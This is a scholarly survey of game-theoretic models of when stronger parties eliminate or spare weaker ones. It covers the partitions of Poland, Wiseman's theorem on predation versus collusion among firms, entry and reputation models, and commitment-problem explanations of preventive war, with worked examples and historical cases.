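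Poland was probably inessential, so this need not contradict the theory. It had a very small army, while each of its neighbours could field well over 100,000 men. Suppose that the strengths of Russia, Austria, Prussia and Poland were 30, 20, 16 and 1. Any two of the great powers would then outweigh the third and Poland together, so no alliance would need Poland.

The number of attackers also mattered. If two states eliminate the only other one, they have to finish exactly equal, or the stronger can overpower the weaker. Three states can eliminate a fourth and still protect each other afterwards, as long as none of them has more than half of their combined power. Russia eventually took over 60% of Poland's land but less than half of its people, and Austria and Prussia together could still resist it.

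In Wagner's explanation, victims survive because attackers cannot control what their allies take. The powers that partitioned Poland largely could, because they agreed on shares in written treaties and each had troops nearby to see whether the others kept to them. Wagner concludes that a greater ability to make binding agreements may make a system of states less stable. Although the partition treaties were not strictly binding, they were easy to check, so they were as bad for Poland as binding ones would have been.

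The partition of 1793 fits less well. Austria got nothing, although Russia made the largest gain of any state in the three partitions. Austria was then at war with revolutionary France, and its partners had offered to support its plan to exchange the Austrian Netherlands for Bavaria, but the exchange never happened. A model in which every state can always switch sides doesn't account for a state that is occupied elsewhere.

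Poland had tried to make itself stronger. In 1788 its parliament voted to raise the army to 100,000 men, and in 1790 it signed a defensive alliance with Prussia. If one unit in the figures above stands for 10,000 soldiers, Poland would have become essential with more than 60,000, because Russia and Poland together would then have outweighed Austria and Prussia. It had roughly that many when Russia invaded in 1792. Prussia refused to help and took its share of the country the next year. The estimates are far too rough to show that Poland had reached that threshold, but they suggest a danger that the basic theory leaves out. A state that is about to become useful as an ally may also be about to become a nuisance to its neighbours, who can act first.

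States further away might have punished the states that partitioned Poland. Niou and Ordeshook (1987), in *The Geographical Imperatives of the Balance of Power in 3-Country Systems*, show that only certain countries can act as the balancer in a stable system, and give Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries as an example. But Britain's strength was its navy, which could do little to help Poland. The Ottomans were close enough to fight Russia, but they lost both of the wars they fought against it between 1768 and 1792.

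Poland's long survival is harder to explain with this theory. Poland had been weak for decades before 1772, and on these assumptions its neighbours could have divided it much earlier. One likely reason they didn't is that Russia already controlled much of Polish politics and preferred influence over the whole country to owning part of it. That motive is closer to a ruler's reason for sparing people he can tax than to preserving a balance of power.

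Prussia later benefited from the kind of restraint that had not saved Poland. Napoleon crushed its army in 1806 and could have abolished the state. Under the Treaty of Tilsit in 1807, he took about half its territory and left the rest to its king, saying he did so out of regard for the Russian emperor, Alexander I. Alexander had good reason to want a buffer between Russia and France. In 1813, Prussia joined him in the war that drove Napoleon out of Germany.

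## Firms that can drive rivals out of the market for good

A firm that spares a struggling competitor takes a risk similar to the one Napoleon took when he spared Prussia. The competitor may recover, build up more cash than the firm that spared it, and start a price war that it will probably win. If bankrupt firms never return, the stronger firm can remove this danger by bankrupting its competitor first.

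Wiseman (2017), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, proves that patient firms may be unable to coexist for this reason. Firms collude when they jointly keep prices high and share the profit, which hurts customers but is a form of restraint between the firms. Predation means cutting prices to drive a rival out.

### Games of survival

In *On Games of Survival*, Milnor and Shapley (1956) analyzed two players with limited resources who repeat a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, until one of them has nothing left. The solution shows how a player's chance of survival depends on its resources. In the simplest case, the players bet one coin at a time on fair tosses, and a player with 7 coins ruins an opponent with 3 coins 70% of the time.

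Players in a zero-sum game have no reason to spare each other because they cannot gain anything together. Wiseman mentions *Repeated two-player games with ruin* (Rubinstein and Rosenthal, 1984) as a later contribution to this small literature. The firms in his own model, by contrast, can profit from peace.

### The model and its main result

In Wiseman's model, several firms compete in every period. Each firm's financial strength is visible to the others and changes randomly, depending partly on its profits. A run of low profits can bankrupt a firm permanently. Any firm can start a price war, and it is more likely to outlast its rivals if it is strong and they are weak. The last firm left earns the monopoly profit πM in every later period.

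Wiseman assumes that firms sharing the highest possible profit are safe from bankruptcy, but that any firm can bankrupt its rivals without being certain to go bankrupt itself. He also assumes that a firm that avoids bankruptcy eventually comes close to every possible level of strength. Each firm will therefore have a turn as the strongest if they all survive long enough.

Let πC(n) be the most that n firms can earn together in a period. Let α*(n) be the chance that a firm at its strongest can be sure of winning a price war against n − 1 rivals at their weakest, whatever they do to stop it. Wiseman's condition is

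α*(n)·πM > πC(n)/n.

The left-hand side is what a very patient firm can expect per period from attacking at its best moment, and the right-hand side is an equal share of the peaceful profit.

In a Nash equilibrium, no firm gains by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. By Theorem 1, if the condition holds for every number of firms from two up to the starting number, and the firms are patient enough, every Nash equilibrium leads almost immediately to a price war that lasts until at most one firm remains. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, so no credible threat can prevent the war.

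The condition is easy to meet when firms sell identical products at the same constant cost and customers buy from the cheapest. Together, such firms can earn no more than a monopolist, so two of them cannot collude if the stronger ever has a better than even chance of winning.

### Why somebody goes bankrupt early

Suppose a monopolist earns 100 per period, two firms together can also earn at most 100, and a firm at its best moment has a 70% chance of winning a price war.

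Either firm can wait until it is at its strongest and its rival is at its weakest, and then attack. A very patient firm gives almost no weight to the wait or to its losses during the war, so this plan is worth nearly 70 per period if both firms survive until then. If both were sure to survive until each had had its chance to attack, each would have to expect at least 70 per period, for a total of 140, but there is only 100 to share.

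The firms therefore cannot both be sure of surviving that long. Let P be the probability that they do. Each firm can secure at least 70P, so 140P cannot exceed 100, and P is at most 5/7, or about 71%. The same reasoning applies again once both have had a turn, so the chance that both survive is at most about 51% for two rounds and at most about 3% for ten.

Ten rounds may take many years, but the bankruptcy comes early in the sense that a sufficiently patient firm hardly minds the delay, however long it is. If several firms are left afterwards, the same argument applies to them, and so on until only one remains.

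The proof depends on a firm at its peak expecting its position to worsen. Wiseman thinks the result probably also holds when firms cannot see each other's strength, though he does not prove it. A firm at its peak can infer that its rivals are probably weaker, so uncertainty about them would not make it hold back.

### A promise that the weaker firm cannot keep

The weaker firm would pay to avoid a war. Suppose it offers the stronger firm 80 out of every 100 forever, which is more than the 70 the stronger firm could get by attacking. Once the weaker firm becomes the stronger, it can get 70 by attacking but only 20 by keeping its promise. It will then stop paying, and its rival can foresee this. This is a commitment problem, and Wiseman notes that firms could avoid the war if they could commit to future prices.

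Even handing over the whole profit may not be enough. Suppose the stronger firm receives all 100 until the power reversal, which is T periods away. After that its rival can secure 70, so it cannot count on more than 30. Leaving aside the time and money that a war takes, it spares its rival only if

100(1 − δ^T) + 30δ^T ≥ 70, or equivalently δ^T ≤ 3/7.

The stronger firm spares its rival only if the discount factor δ is no higher than 0.84 when the reversal is 5 periods away, 0.96 when it is 20 periods away, and 0.98 when it is 50 periods away. A reversal expected soon therefore makes elimination more likely, which is not the case among political parties that cannot prevent each other's return to office.

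### When a price war hurts the attacker more

An attacker may lose more in a price war than its victim. Wiseman analyzes two firms whose costs rise with the square of their output. Two such firms can produce more cheaply than one, so together they earn between one and two times the monopoly profit. To bankrupt its rival, the attacker has to produce so much that the price falls to zero. It loses money on everything it makes, while the rival can stop producing and lose nothing.

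Each firm has K levels of financial strength above bankruptcy. In a war neither firm can recover, and the attacker weakens at θ times the victim's rate. An attacker that starts at the top against a victim at the bottom fails only if it falls K levels before the victim falls one. When such falls are rare, the next one is the attacker's with probability θ/(1 + θ), so its chance of winning is

1 − (θ/(1 + θ))^K.

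If joint profit is 1.5 times monopoly profit, each firm's half is 75% of what a monopolist earns, so attacking pays only if the chance of winning is above 75%. When both firms weaken at the same rate, the attacker's chance of winning is exactly 75% with two levels and 88% with three. Wiseman reports that collusion fails with 3 or more levels in this case, with 4 or more if the attacker weakens twice as fast as the victim, and with 15 or more if it weakens ten times as fast. The other rows of the table apply the formula to different joint profits.

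| Joint profit relative to monopoly profit | Levels needed at equal rates | Attacker weakens twice as fast | Attacker weakens ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| 1.8 | 4 | 6 | 25 |

A costly war therefore protects the weaker firm only if the gap in strength can never become very large.

### Free steamboat rides

From 1824 to 1826, two steamboat lines competed for passengers between New Jersey and Manhattan. Cornelius Vanderbilt ran the Union Line, which at one point charged no fare and gave passengers a free dinner. The Exchange Line had much less money and eventually collapsed. Edward Renehan, a Vanderbilt biographer, writes that the Union Line regarded its losses as an investment in future prices.

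The case shows that a rich firm may accept heavy losses to outlast a poor one, but a wish for a monopoly would explain that too. In Wiseman's theory, the stronger firm attacks because its lead may not last, but nothing in his account of the steamboat war shows that Vanderbilt worried about this.

Wiseman also describes how Southern Bell Telephone turned down a rival's offer of a truce in Lynchburg, Virginia, around 1900. In 1903 it bought its competitor in Richmond for a third of the original asking price, after five years of heavy losses. Buying a rival removes it from the market, as bankruptcy does.

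The economist Josh Lerner's study of disk drives, which Wiseman cites, comes closer to a test. In the later 1980s, when financing was scarce, firms charged less for drives that competed closely with those of poorly funded rivals that made only disk drives. The study links low prices to a rival's weakness, but it does not show that firms feared the rival's recovery. A better test would compare price wars that began when the stronger firm expected its lead to shrink with those that began when its lead looked secure.

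### When firms can still live together

Many industries have several firms that coexist for decades, and the theorem fails in several situations that could explain this.

Two firms may earn more together than either would alone. One example is a long street with a shop at each end and customers who dislike walking. In Wiseman's version, the two shops together earn twice what one would earn alone, because a single shop cannot profitably serve the far end. Neither owner would therefore gain by ruining the other shop, even if success were certain.

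Collusion can also last if financial strength stays constant. A firm with a permanent 70% chance of winning a war could take 70% of the profit, and neither side would gain from fighting. But if one firm has a lasting advantage, such as lower costs, and the size of that advantage varies, it will still want to attack when the advantage is greatest.

Sometimes firms cannot eliminate each other. In the 1880s, American courts relieved bankrupt railroads of most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices to win more business. A railroad that bankrupted a competitor could therefore expect the competitor to come back with lower prices. The injured firm could still retaliate, so the ordinary theory of repeated games applied to the railroads' cartel.

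Impatience can also help firms collude. In one market in Wiseman's 2017 *Supplement to “When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?”*, three firms can collude when δ is 0.9 but not when it is 0.95. Greater patience helps in another market, where four firms can collude at 0.82 but not at 0.8. As in the first section's elimination game, patience raises the value of both lasting peace and sole survival, and either effect can be larger.

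The number of firms matters for similar reasons. In the market where three firms can collude at 0.9, two or four firms cannot. With only one rival, an attacker has a good chance of winning, while with three rivals, its share of the peaceful profit is too small to keep it from attacking. Three firms can collude only narrowly, since the best attack is worth 33.28% of monopoly profit and peace is worth 33.33%.

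### Paying the stronger firm while it is ahead

Even where equal sharing fails, firms may be able to collude by giving a larger share of the profit to whichever is currently stronger. In an example with two firms and a δ of 0.95, a strong firm facing a weak one can get 51% of monopoly profit from a price war, so it would not accept half. Wiseman shows that the firms can collude if the stronger one gets 90% of the profit while it is ahead and they split it evenly when they are equally strong. Colluding is then worth 64% of monopoly profit to the stronger firm, including the periods when it will be behind, while its best attack is worth 58%.

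The weaker firm's payment also delays the reversal by helping its rival stay strong. In this example, a strong firm has a 17% chance of becoming weak in any period if it earns half the profit, but only 5% if it earns 90%. The weaker firm accepts this because peace is worth 36% to it, compared with 27% from an attack.

This arrangement also depends on the firms' limited patience. The strong firm has about a 68% chance of winning a war, and the two firms' best chances of winning add up to more than 100%. If the firms were patient enough, Theorem 1 would apply and no division of the profit could prevent a war.

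In another of Wiseman's examples, the firms collude when they are equally strong and fight a price war when one gets ahead. These price wars last 9.3 periods on average, and 44% of them end because the stronger firm weakens and the two start colluding again. If both firms start out weak, one goes bankrupt after 106 periods on average, compared with 8.6 if they fight constantly.

### Entrants who would finish the punishment

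The model so far has no new entrants, so nobody is left to punish the survivor of a price war. Theorem 3 adds a stream of potential entrants, each of which can pay a fixed cost to join the market. Firms selling identical products can then collude again, even if they are very patient.

A single survivor attracts entrants because they have to outlast only one opponent. Suppose that all firms are equally strong, entry costs 500, and an entrant that outlasts everyone expects to earn 3,000 before the next challenger arrives. Against one incumbent, an entrant's chance of success is 1/2 and its expected earnings are 1,500, so it enters. Against six, its chance is 1/7 and its expected earnings are about 429, which is less than the cost of entry, so it stays out.

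In Wiseman's equilibrium, the members of a large enough cartel charge the monopoly price and jointly fight any outsider that enters. They also fight any member that cuts its price. If that member outlasts the others, new entrants keep fighting it until it goes bankrupt, because those that outlast it can then start colluding. These entrants play the same part as the new rivals in the game between rulers.

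Each member is safe because the others need its help to keep outsiders away. Wiseman cites Fiona Scott Morton's research on British shipping cartels around 1900, which cut prices together when a new line entered and were more likely to do so if the newcomer had little money. He also notes that allowing entry does not guarantee collusion, because other equilibria have lower prices.

### When new rivals keep appearing

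Robert Bork and other American legal scholars doubted that predation would happen often, because another entrant could soon take the victim's place. *Duopoly with Both Ruin and Entry*, by Rosenthal and Spady (1989), models an extreme case in which a new firm immediately replaces any firm that fails. A firm that ruins its rival may then face one that is harder to deal with. But a firm close to ruin has little to lose by playing aggressively, which makes it an attractive target.

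Rey, Spiegel and Stahl (2025), in *A Dynamic Model of Predation*, study an incumbent that faces one potential entrant after another. After a rival enters, the incumbent can accommodate it or fight, and the rival then decides whether to stay. A rival that leaves may return later, so exit in this model is weaker than elimination.

As in the game between rulers, let μ be the probability that a new rival appears in any period. Suppose the incumbent earns 100 alone, 40 when it accommodates a rival and nothing while it fights. Fighting costs it 40 once and gains it 60 in each period that it then has to itself, so the ratio of cost to benefit is 2/3. If rivals keep entering whenever they can, fighting each one pays as long as

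(1 − μ)δ/(1 − (1 − μ)δ) ≥ 2/3.

When δ is 0.9, this holds if μ is at most about 56%. Bork's argument is right if new rivals appear more often than that and are willing to enter.

Future rivals restrain an incumbent only if they would enter despite its threats, and they may not. If one period's profit does not cover the cost of entering, a rival that expects a fight stays out, and the incumbent keeps its monopoly without fighting. The condition then becomes δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2/3, which holds when δ is at least 0.4, even if a potential entrant appears in every period.

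Whether predation works also depends on what the rival expects. A rival that expects to be left alone from the next period on may stay in the market through one period of losses, so fighting it achieves nothing. At a δ of 0.9, it would accept a loss of 90 now for a profit of 10 in every later period. Accommodation and predation can therefore both be equilibria in the same market. Rey and colleagues prove that whenever both are, the incumbent prefers predation.

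They also examine a proposal by the legal scholar Aaron Edlin to freeze an incumbent's prices for 12 to 18 months after a much cheaper entrant arrives. Suppose entry costs 100 and a rival earns 40 per period until the incumbent fights. At a δ of 0.9, a freeze lasting two periods after the period of entry raises the rival's total to about 108, so entering pays even if the rival expects to be driven out afterwards. The incumbent may still attack as soon as the freeze ends, and in this example it would do so whenever μ is below 56%.

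### Reputation under the threat of exit

An incumbent may also fight to discourage later entrants. In the standard theory of reputation, a patient player can imitate somebody who always behaves in a certain way, until others expect that behaviour. Luo (2025), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, shows that this can fail when the player building the reputation may have to leave the game for good. The risk of exit makes the future less valuable, and the player may have to leave before it has convinced anybody.

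In Luo's example, a chain store faces a new potential entrant in each period. The store earns 2 if the entrant stays out, 1 if it accommodates the entrant and 0 if it fights. An entrant gains 1 if the store accommodates it and loses 1 if the store fights. The store gets its payoff only if it survives the period. Luo does not discount later payoffs, so only the risk of exit makes them worth less.

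Suppose the store has a 90% chance of surviving a period without entry, but only a 1% chance after entry, whether it fights or not. If everybody knew the store would always fight, it would never face entry, and its expected total payoff would be 18. Entrants think there is a small chance that the store is the type that always fights.

In one equilibrium, the first entrant comes in and an ordinary store accommodates it. If the store survives, all later entrants stay out because they expect it to fight from then on. Accommodating is therefore worth 0.01 × (1 + 18) = 0.19, while fighting and then deterring everyone is worth 0.01 × 18 = 0.18. So the store accommodates and probably goes under, even though a reputation would have been worth 18.

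Luo proves a general version of this result, in which the player gets almost nothing in some equilibrium, however much a reputation could be worth. He also rules such equilibria out by requiring entrants to act the same way whenever they hold the same belief about the store's type. Once the store accommodates, everybody knows it is ordinary, so every later entrant comes in. Accommodating is then worth only about 0.01, so the store would rather fight, and entrants stay away from the start.

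The bad equilibrium also depends on the store having nearly the same low chance of surviving entry whether it fights or accommodates. If fighting raised that chance to 10%, fighting would be worth 1.8 and the store would not accommodate.

Luo's store wants a reputation for fighting, but a reputation for mercy would have the same weakness. A stronger party that is likely to disappear soon has little reason to spare others for the sake of its reputation, because it may be gone before they can repay it.

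### Other games that a player can end

Wiseman extends his theorem to games in which each player sometimes has the chance to end the game and collect a payoff that depends on current conditions. Very patient players end the game almost immediately, even if continuing would give them more in total than ending it then, provided that two requirements are met. First, the sum of the payoffs that each player could secure by ending the game at the best moment for that player must exceed the most that the players could earn together by continuing. Second, conditions must keep changing so that each player's best moment recurs.

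His suggested applications include the timing of elections and an employer who tries to break a strike by offering workers higher wages one at a time, with each offer open only briefly. In a coalition government of two parties, either party may be able to force an election. If each could secure 60% of the benefits of office by calling one when its polls were best, their claims would total 120%, and the government would probably not last. Elections fit the model less closely than bankruptcy does, since a party that loses can return. Wiseman considers war between states a more natural application, with military strength taking the place of cash.

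## Declining states and preventive war

A firm in Wiseman's model attacks at its peak because it expects to be weaker later, and governments sometimes reason the same way. A state whose rival has a faster-growing population, economy or army may start a preventive war to stop the balance of power from turning against it. If the state wins completely, its rival can never overtake it.

The declining state could try to avoid war through future reciprocity, by leaving its rival in peace and asking for equally good treatment after the power reversal. The rival would gladly promise this, but like the weaker firm in a price war, it would have reason to break its promise once it became the stronger of the two.

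### Why rational states fight at all

War destroys things both sides want, so there should always be some agreement both would prefer to fighting. Suppose two states share an income of 1 per period, and a war would permanently destroy a tenth of it and give the rest to the winner. If the stronger state has an 80% chance of winning, war is worth 0.72 per period to the stronger state and 0.18 to the weaker. Both would do better with any division that gives the stronger state between 0.72 and 0.82.

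Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives reasons why two sensible governments might fail to agree. One is that each knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and has reason to bluff. Another is that they cannot trust each other to keep an agreement. This commitment problem alone can cause preventive war, even if both governments know exactly how strong each is and will be.

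Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the same difficulty explains wars over indivisible things, such as a holy city. Two states could avoid fighting by drawing lots for the city, with odds that match their chances of winning a war. But the loser could refuse to hand the city over.

Now suppose the stronger state's chance of winning will fall from 80% to 50% in the next period and stay there. A permanent division of 0.77 to 0.23 would still be better for both states than war today. But the declining state can foresee that the rising state would no longer accept 0.23 after the shift, because it could then expect 0.45 from a war.

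### When the declining state attacks

Let p be the declining state's present chance of winning a war, p′ its chance from the next period on, c the fraction of the income that a war destroys, and δ the discount factor. If the state attacks now, it expects p(1 − c) per period.

If it keeps the peace, the rising state can give it the whole income for one period, which is worth 1 − δ as a per-period average. After that, the rising state can get (1 − p′)(1 − c) by fighting, and nobody would believe a promise to live on less. The most it can credibly leave to the declining state in later periods is therefore 1 − (1 − p′)(1 − c). The declining state attacks if

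p(1 − c) > (1 − δ) + δ[1 − (1 − p′)(1 − c)].

If c is 0.1, δ is 0.9 and p is 0.8, war follows when p′ is below about 0.65. In the example, where p′ is 0.5, the declining state can expect 0.72 from attacking and at most 0.595 from peace.

The table shows how far a state that now has an 80% chance of winning must expect that chance to fall before it attacks.

| Fraction destroyed by war, c | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
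|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 0.38 | below 0.56 | below 0.65 | below 0.69 |
| 0.2 | below 0.10 | below 0.36 | below 0.50 | below 0.55 |
| 0.3 | never | below 0.10 | below 0.30 | below 0.37 |

Patience makes war more likely because the rising state can compensate its rival only at the beginning, while the losses from the shift continue forever. If both states are extremely patient, one period's income hardly matters, and the condition becomes

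(p − p′)(1 − c) > c.

When a war destroys a tenth of the income, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is then enough.

Powell argues more generally that bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides could save by avoiding a fight. In the example, the rising state can secure 0.18 per period now and 0.45 after the shift, which is worth 0.405 today. The difference is 0.225, but avoiding war saves only 0.1. Powell applies the same condition to coups, civil wars and legislators who set up public agencies in wasteful ways so that their successors cannot control them.

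### How much generosity could achieve

The inequality assumes that the rising state leaves its rival as much as it credibly can. Fearon's model is less favourable to peace because the rising state makes the demands. After the shift, the rising state takes everything that both sides save by not fighting, so the declining state gets only what it could get from a war. With the same numbers as before, the declining state attacks if its chance of winning will fall from 80% to below about 77%.

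A reputation for generosity could therefore make a difference when the expected fall is between about 4 and 15 points. In that range, the declining state would attack unless it expected its rival to share the savings. If the expected fall were larger, it would prefer war to even the most generous credible treatment.

The argument applies even if the declining state does not fear an attack. Fearon stresses that it fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to demand far more from the Americans in peacetime.

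The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting in the next period rather than accepting worse terms, the rising state would have less reason to demand them, and a war today would be unnecessary. But once the declining state's chances of winning have fallen, fighting over a slightly worse offer no longer makes sense.

### Decline over many periods

Large shifts in military power are usually gradual. If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 80% to 50% in ten equal steps, no single step comes close to meeting the condition above. Krainin, whose three-state bargaining model appears earlier, argued in later work that slow shifts can still cause war.

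The declining state may attack because its losses after the shift add up. Suppose the rising state gives it the entire income until the shift is complete, T periods from now. After that, the rising state can secure 0.45 per period by fighting, so the declining state can expect at most 1 − 0.45δ^T from peace. If δ^T is above 0.62, this is less than the 0.72 it expects from attacking now.

| Length of the decline | Peace cannot last through it if δ is above |
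|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.62 |
| 5 periods | 0.91 |
| 10 periods | 0.954 |
| 20 periods | 0.977 |
| 50 periods | 0.991 |

If a period is a year, a government that discounts next year's income by 5% could accept a decline spread over ten years. One that discounts it by only 2% would go to war before a twenty-year decline was over. A slow shift gives the rising state more time to make concessions in return for its survival, but it has to give up almost everything it has.

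### Strength that keeps changing

If power shifts permanently, the rising state will never need mercy again, so it has no selfish reason to repay the other state's earlier restraint. Restraint might be easier if power kept shifting back and forth, since each state would repeatedly need good treatment from the other.

*War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) studies any number of countries whose strength varies at random, depending partly on what they consume. In this model, war is inevitable if the countries are patient enough, and it quickly spreads to the whole network. As with Wiseman's firms, a country at its peak that eliminates all its rivals will never need mercy, which is the most it could hope for later if it spared one.

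Peace between two very patient states can last if their relative strength stays the same, but large shifts in strength can prevent this. Suppose again that a war destroys a tenth of the income. If each state will at some time have an 80% chance of winning, each can expect 0.72 of the income from attacking at its best moment. These claims add up to 1.44, more than there is to share. If the two are always equally strong, each can expect only 0.45 from war, so a division that satisfies both is easy to find. The same is true if one state always has an 80% chance and the other always has 20%, because their claims are then 0.72 and 0.18, which add up to 0.90.

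The states can also share the income peacefully if they take turns at being stronger, as long as neither ever has more than about a 56% chance of winning. A permanently weak state may therefore be safer than one that is sometimes nearly as strong as its neighbour and sometimes much stronger.

### Striking first

A state can also lose a military advantage by deciding not to use it today. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other, however long they expect to be neighbours.

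Let f be the amount by which attacking first raises a state's chance of winning and being attacked lowers it. Powell shows that patient states cannot keep the peace if

2f(1 − c) > c.

With c at 0.1, war follows if striking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 11 percentage points. The same threshold applies to a permanent shift in power between very patient states, because a state that lets its opponent strike first has in effect allowed power to shift by 2f.

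Fearon doubts that this problem alone often causes wars. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks it more plausible that the advantages of attacking first leave fewer agreements that both sides would keep, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

### Giving ground a little at a time

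When states bargain over territory, a concession can shift the balance of power. Each piece of land the weaker state gives up makes it weaker still and invites another demand, so one might expect it to fight before giving up any.

According to Powell, Fearon proved in 1996 that states never fight if the chance of winning changes smoothly with the amount of territory a state holds. The aggressor always demands just enough to leave its victim indifferent between accepting and going to war.

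Suppose that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, that δ is 0.9, and that a war would cost the defender as much as the whole territory earns in two periods. Starting from an equal division, the aggressor can demand another 2% of the territory each period, and after 15 periods it holds 80%. At that point, a war would cost the defender as much as the defender could expect to win, so the defender gives up the rest.

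The defender disappears without a war, and fighting would never have been better for it. Its ability to fight only slows its elimination. There is also no sudden attack for outsiders to respond to.

Fearon explains that war is possible only if land comes in pieces so large that handing over even the smallest one causes a jump in the enemy's chance of winning. In 1938, Czechoslovakia had to give Germany the Sudetenland, which contained the main Czechoslovak border fortifications. Less than six months later, German troops occupied Prague without a battle.

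Finland refused to make such a concession in 1939. Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns were reluctant largely because they did not trust Stalin to stop there. They lost the war that followed and gave up far more land than he had first asked for, but they kept their independence. Fearon adds that a small state may fight a war it expects to lose to become known as hard to subjugate. This would help explain Finland's refusal, which looks like a mistake if one counts only the territory.

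### Wars that the loser survives

In most of these models, the winner of a war takes everything and the loser plays no further part. Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020), in *A Theory of Power Wars*, consider wars that the loser may survive. They distinguish a side's military power, which is its chance of winning a war, from its political power, which determines its share of income in peacetime.

Their game has two periods. In each period, both sides see the cost of war, which varies randomly between zero and one period's income, and then decide whether to attack. A war in the first period is decisive with probability k, in which case the winner takes everything for both periods. Otherwise the winner gains some military and political power, and the loser remains in the game. A war in the second period is always decisive.

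If only one period is left, the probability of war equals the gap between a side's share of military power and its share of political power. A side with 70% of the military power and 40% of the political power can expect to gain 30% of the income by fighting. It attacks whenever war would cost less than that, which happens 30% of the time. Equal military power does not prevent war if the institutions give one side much less than half of the political power.

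To see how the loser's survival affects the first period, suppose that an indecisive war transfers some of each kind of power from the loser to the winner, in an amount equal to half of the smaller side's share.

| Military and political power of the stronger side | War if every war is decisive | War if the first war never is |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 40% | 56% | 16% |
| 70% and 70% | 0% | 12% |

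In the first row, the stronger side is badly treated in peace. It attacks much less often when it cannot eliminate its opponent, because victory is worth less.

In the second row, the stronger side already gets 70% of the income. A decisive war would give it a 70% chance of getting everything, which is no better on average, and it would also have to pay for the war. An indecisive war shifts power by the same amount whoever wins, and the stronger side is more likely to win. It can therefore expect to gain from attacking the weaker side in a series of limited wars, without eliminating it, even though it would never risk a single decisive war.

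Herrera and colleagues also find that a war is more likely to continue if the militarily stronger side has less political power than military power, and if political power is more unequal than military power. A side with 60% of the military power but only 10% of the political power would start a war in the second period half the time if the first period was peaceful, and 65% of the time if it had won an indecisive war in the first. Victory increases its military power more than its share of the income, which gives it more reason to fight.

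In a later version of the model, the two sides can bargain over each period's income. War then does not occur in the last period, but it may still occur in the first, because the sides cannot agree in advance on how they will use any power they gain. Herrera and colleagues report that data on wars between states are consistent with their predictions, but these data show only correlations, and a state's share of the benefits of peace is hard to measure separately from its strength.

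### Laboratory tests

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley tests Fearon's model in a laboratory with players who earn real money. The experimenter can influence how much future earnings matter to players by setting the chance of another round, whereas historians can seldom tell how much a leader cared about income twenty years away.

In each round, player A proposes a division of a fixed resource. If B accepts, they move on to the next round, if there is one. If B rejects, both pay a cost and a lottery gives one of them the whole resource. A has a better chance of winning the lottery from the second round on, so B is like a declining state. Tingley varies the chance that play continues.

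Suppose A's chance of winning the lottery rises from 30% to 80%, and a rejection costs B a tenth of the resource. If another round is unlikely, A can satisfy B with a good first offer. If the chance of another round is above about 42%, B should reject every first offer, even one that gives B the entire resource.

Tingley finds that a higher chance of further rounds makes costly breakdowns more common. The effect is strongest once players have more experience of the game, which counts against confusion as the reason they reject offers. A dislike of being exploited later could still add to the effect.

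The experiment by McBride and Skaperdas described in the first section also found more conflict when the future mattered more, although neither of its players was in decline. Together, the two experiments suggest that the fear of a worse bargain later and the prospect of a permanent win can each lead patient people to fight.

*The Costs of Conflict* challenges McBride and Skaperdas's assumption that a war destroys the same amount however heavily armed the adversaries are. If more arms cause more destruction, cooperation becomes more likely. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, adversaries fight whenever δ is above D/(D + E), where D is the value destroyed and E the arms spending that victory would save. If an arms race raises E from 10 to 40 while D stays at 20, the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.33. But if D is always twice E, the threshold stays at 0.67, because the greater destruction offsets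 the greater saving from victory.

Researchers have had more trouble finding the effect outside the laboratory. Tingley discusses a study that used shared membership of international organisations, economic growth and the time until the next election as signs of how much two states care about their future dealings. All of these could affect the likelihood of war for other reasons. A government facing an election, for example, may avoid war because voters dislike casualties.

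### Preventive motives in real wars

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The best-known case is Germany's decision to risk war in 1914. German leaders feared that Russia's army would soon be too strong for them. Fearon describes how the commitment problem made this fear hard to remove. Russia could have promised not to press Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but once it was stronger, it would have been tempted to pursue a more aggressive policy, and Austria-Hungary would have had to accept it.

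Yet the Germans seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would let Austria punish Serbia. Fearon therefore concludes that the expected shift made them more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself. He also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that preventive motives are rarely enough on their own to cause war.

Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor until 1890, argued both for and against preventive war. Tingley quotes his remark that no government that considered war inevitable would let its enemy choose the moment. He later compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death".

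Some attackers do not seem to be declining. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Germany and Japan were weak but rising states when they went to war in the 1930s and 1940s. The models of Fearon and Powell imply that a rising state should want peace so that it can keep growing.

Japan's attack in December 1941 fits the idea of preventive war better if one considers what its leaders expected after that summer, when the United States, Britain and the Netherlands cut off most of its oil. The navy's reserves would have lasted no more than about two years. Japan had been rising for decades, but its leaders now expected a rapid decline. Its opponents had created that expectation and could have changed it by restoring the oil supply, but Japan would still have had to trust them not to cut it off again.

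### Limiting or sharing the new power

A rising state that cannot promise to behave well may be able to limit how strong it becomes. In the worked example, the declining state keeps the peace if its chance of winning never falls below 65%. The rising state gains by accepting this limit, because it can expect 0.28 per period in peace instead of 0.18 from a war now. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to limit its new strength or even to give some of it away.

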